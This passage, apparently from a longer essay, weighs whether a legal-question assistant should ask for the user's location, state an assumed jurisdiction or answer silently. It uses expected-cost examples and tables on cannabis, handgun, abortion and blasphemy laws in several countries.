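This scoring rewards an assistant for stopping once it knows enough. But every correct result is worth 1, so a mistake about a weapon would count as much as one about a parking permit. The benchmark also treats each possible meaning as equally likely. When the location is missing, that would encourage too many questions, as would simulating one user per jurisdiction.

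### A false yes and a false no

A single figure for harm does not distinguish a false yes, which tells someone that a crime is legal, from a false no, which tells them that a legal act is a crime. A false no usually does less harm, but the user is unlikely to discover it because nothing happens to reveal it.

The law of the assumed place determines which error occurs. If the assistant assumes a place where the act is legal, every wrong answer is a false yes. Suppose a false yes costs 100 and a false no costs 5. If the act is legal in the assumed place, the silent default in the example still has an expected cost of 15.

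Saying no to everyone would cost more than twice as much as asking. In the example, the act is legal for 85% of users (the 75% in the assumed place and another 10% elsewhere under the same law). Telling them all that it is a crime would cost 0.85 × 5 = 4.25, which is still less than 15 even though the answer is wrong for most users. If a false no cost 50 instead of 5, saying no to everyone would cost 42.5 and be by far the worst reply.

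### Cannabis, firearms, abortion and blasphemy

The harm from each error and users' willingness to name a place vary with the subject. Legislatures and courts can change the laws below, so an assistant should check the current text before relying on them.

Canada's federal Cannabis Act allows adults to carry up to 30 grams of dried cannabis in public, while Singapore's Misuse of Drugs Act makes both possession and use a crime. Wrongly saying that cannabis is legal is much worse than wrongly saying that it is illegal, at least for recreational use, so an assistant should usually ask for the location before answering. The location may not be enough, because section 8A of the Singapore Act also covers drug use abroad by citizens and permanent residents. A Singaporean student in Toronto who asks about smoking cannabis therefore needs to know about both laws. An assistant that asks only where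 the user will be can still wrongly say that it is legal, unless it also warns that some countries punish their citizens for using drugs abroad.

Section 46.02 of the Texas Penal Code generally lets people aged 21 or over carry a handgun without a licence if they may lawfully possess one. New York's Penal Law generally requires a licence even to keep a handgun at home. An answer labelled "Assuming you're in the United States" therefore wouldn't tell the user which rule applies. The assistant should ask which state the user means and whether they will take the gun into another one, because a Texan driving to New York could commit a serious offence by carrying a handgun as Texas law allows.

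Section 123466 of California's Health and Safety Code protects the right to an abortion before the fetus is viable. Chapter 170A of the Texas Health and Safety Code bans nearly all abortions, with an exception for certain medical emergencies. Assuming the wrong state can do serious harm in either case. A Californian who is wrongly told that abortion is illegal may lose weeks in which she could have had the procedure, or travel to another state unnecessarily. A Texan who is wrongly told that it is legal may lose the time she needed to arrange care elsewhere. The Texas chapter penalises those who perform abortions but exempts the pregnant woman, so the answer to "Is it a crime?" also depends on which of them the question is about.

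People asking about abortion may also have good reason not to name their state. If 40% would leave when asked for it, a list is the better choice in the example. A list grouped by rule could cover every state. If it cost 3 to read instead of 2, the total cost for an American user would be 3, because no state would be missing, compared with 5 for asking.

The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 abolished the common-law offences of blasphemy in England and Wales. Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code makes insulting the Prophet Muhammad punishable by death. Most people who ask an English-language assistant whether blasphemy is legal may live where it is, but a false yes could be catastrophic for the few who don't. Suppose that assuming a jurisdiction without saying so gives a false yes to one user in 200, and that each false yes has a harm of 10,000. The expected cost is 50, compared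 with 15 in the main example. A label naming the assumed jurisdiction would reduce it to about 10 if 80% of users noticed it.

Only asking where the user is may not help, because a user who leaves without replying may still post the remark. Someone in Pakistan may also be afraid to say where they are. The assistant should first warn that some countries, including Pakistan, punish blasphemy with death, and then let the user choose whether to name a place.

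### Should one rule cover every question?

When a question clearly depends on the jurisdiction and the user hasn't given one, Wang and Suresh recommend that the assistant explain that the rules vary and ask for the location before answering. If it must answer immediately, they say it should briefly compare several places instead, and if it answers for a single country, it should say so at the start. They acknowledge that frequent questions are a burden, especially for newcomers who don't know the local terms.

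The example supports asking first when the harm is 100 and few users leave. It doesn't support asking first when 40% of users leave or when the harm is 5. With a harm of 5, asking has nearly four times the expected cost of stating an assumption. Wang and Suresh's audit involved no users, so it can't show whether asking first is better.

The opposing view is that an assistant should answer first, state its assumption and let the user correct it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's general guidance leans this way, though Anthropic's doesn't require the assistant to state the assumption. This works well when mistakes do little harm and users notice them. When the harm of a mistake is set at 100, the expected cost is 3.4 even if 80% of users notice the mistake, so this is a poor rule for questions about weapons or drugs.

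A third approach is to vary the reply with the question. Zhang and Choi, in *Clarify When Necessary*, say the decision should depend on how much the user values speed over care, and whether one interpretation is much more likely than the rest. Dong and colleagues also include the stakes as a factor. Some evidence from health conversations suggests that a flexible rule saves effort. *Ask or Answer* describes a system for correcting health misinformation that learned when to ask first, and used about 30% fewer turns than systems that always asked first.

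The table applies the three rules to two sets of questions, using the costs from the worked example with 10% of users leaving. Low-stakes questions have a harm of 5 and high-stakes ones a harm of 100.

| Rule | Half low-stakes, half high-stakes | 90% low-stakes, 10% high-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always state an assumption | 1.98 | 0.84 |
| Ask only when stakes are high | 1.28 | 0.70 |

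Varying the reply has the lowest expected cost in both columns, but these figures assume that the assistant always judges the stakes correctly. Treating a low-stakes question as high-stakes adds 1.45 to the cost, and the opposite mistake adds 1.4. If the two kinds of question are equally common, varying the reply remains the best choice until the assistant misjudges nearly half of them. If 90% are low-stakes, always stating an assumption becomes better once the assistant misjudges about 10%, mainly because varying the reply then leads to many unnecessary questions.

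That standard is hard to meet, since models did poorly in *InsufficiencyBench* at spotting which missing facts matter. Developers could make the judgement easier by setting a few fixed triggers for asking, such as a possible criminal charge, a filing deadline or a medical procedure. If none applied, the assistant would state an assumption. These triggers would miss some serious cases, but lawyers could review them in advance, which they can't do when the model makes a new judgement in each conversation.

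### Who bears the errors

If an assistant silently assumes that every user is in the place where 75% of them are, the assumption does not harm that 75%. The law differs for 60% of the other users, and each of those affected suffers 100 units of harm, so the average harm among the other 25% is 60. The average across all users is 15, but the harm falls entirely on that 25%.

| Reply | Harm | User in the assumed place | User elsewhere |
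|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Stated assumption | 100 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Asking | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent default | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Stated assumption | 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Asking | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Asking burdens both groups equally if they are equally likely to leave. When the harm is 5, the stated assumption is better for both groups, so neither has reason to object. When the harm is 100, the assumption saves most users a question but leaves the rest with a loss of 13 each.

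The two groups' interests also conflict at much lower stakes. Asking is better for users outside the assumed place once the harm exceeds about 8, but it is better for the average user only above 53. Between those values, a company that does what is best for the average user will state an assumption, although the users most likely to get the wrong law would be better off if the assistant asked.

The gap may be wider in practice, because newcomers are less likely to notice that a rule comes from another jurisdiction. If only half of the users outside the assumed place noticed the label, their expected cost at a harm of 100 would rise from 13 to about 31. Wang and Suresh point out that such users may also overlook rights and public services available to them. A company can check for this by calculating the expected cost separately for users outside the assumed place, and having the assistant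 ask for a location whenever a stated assumption would have a much higher expected cost for them than a question.
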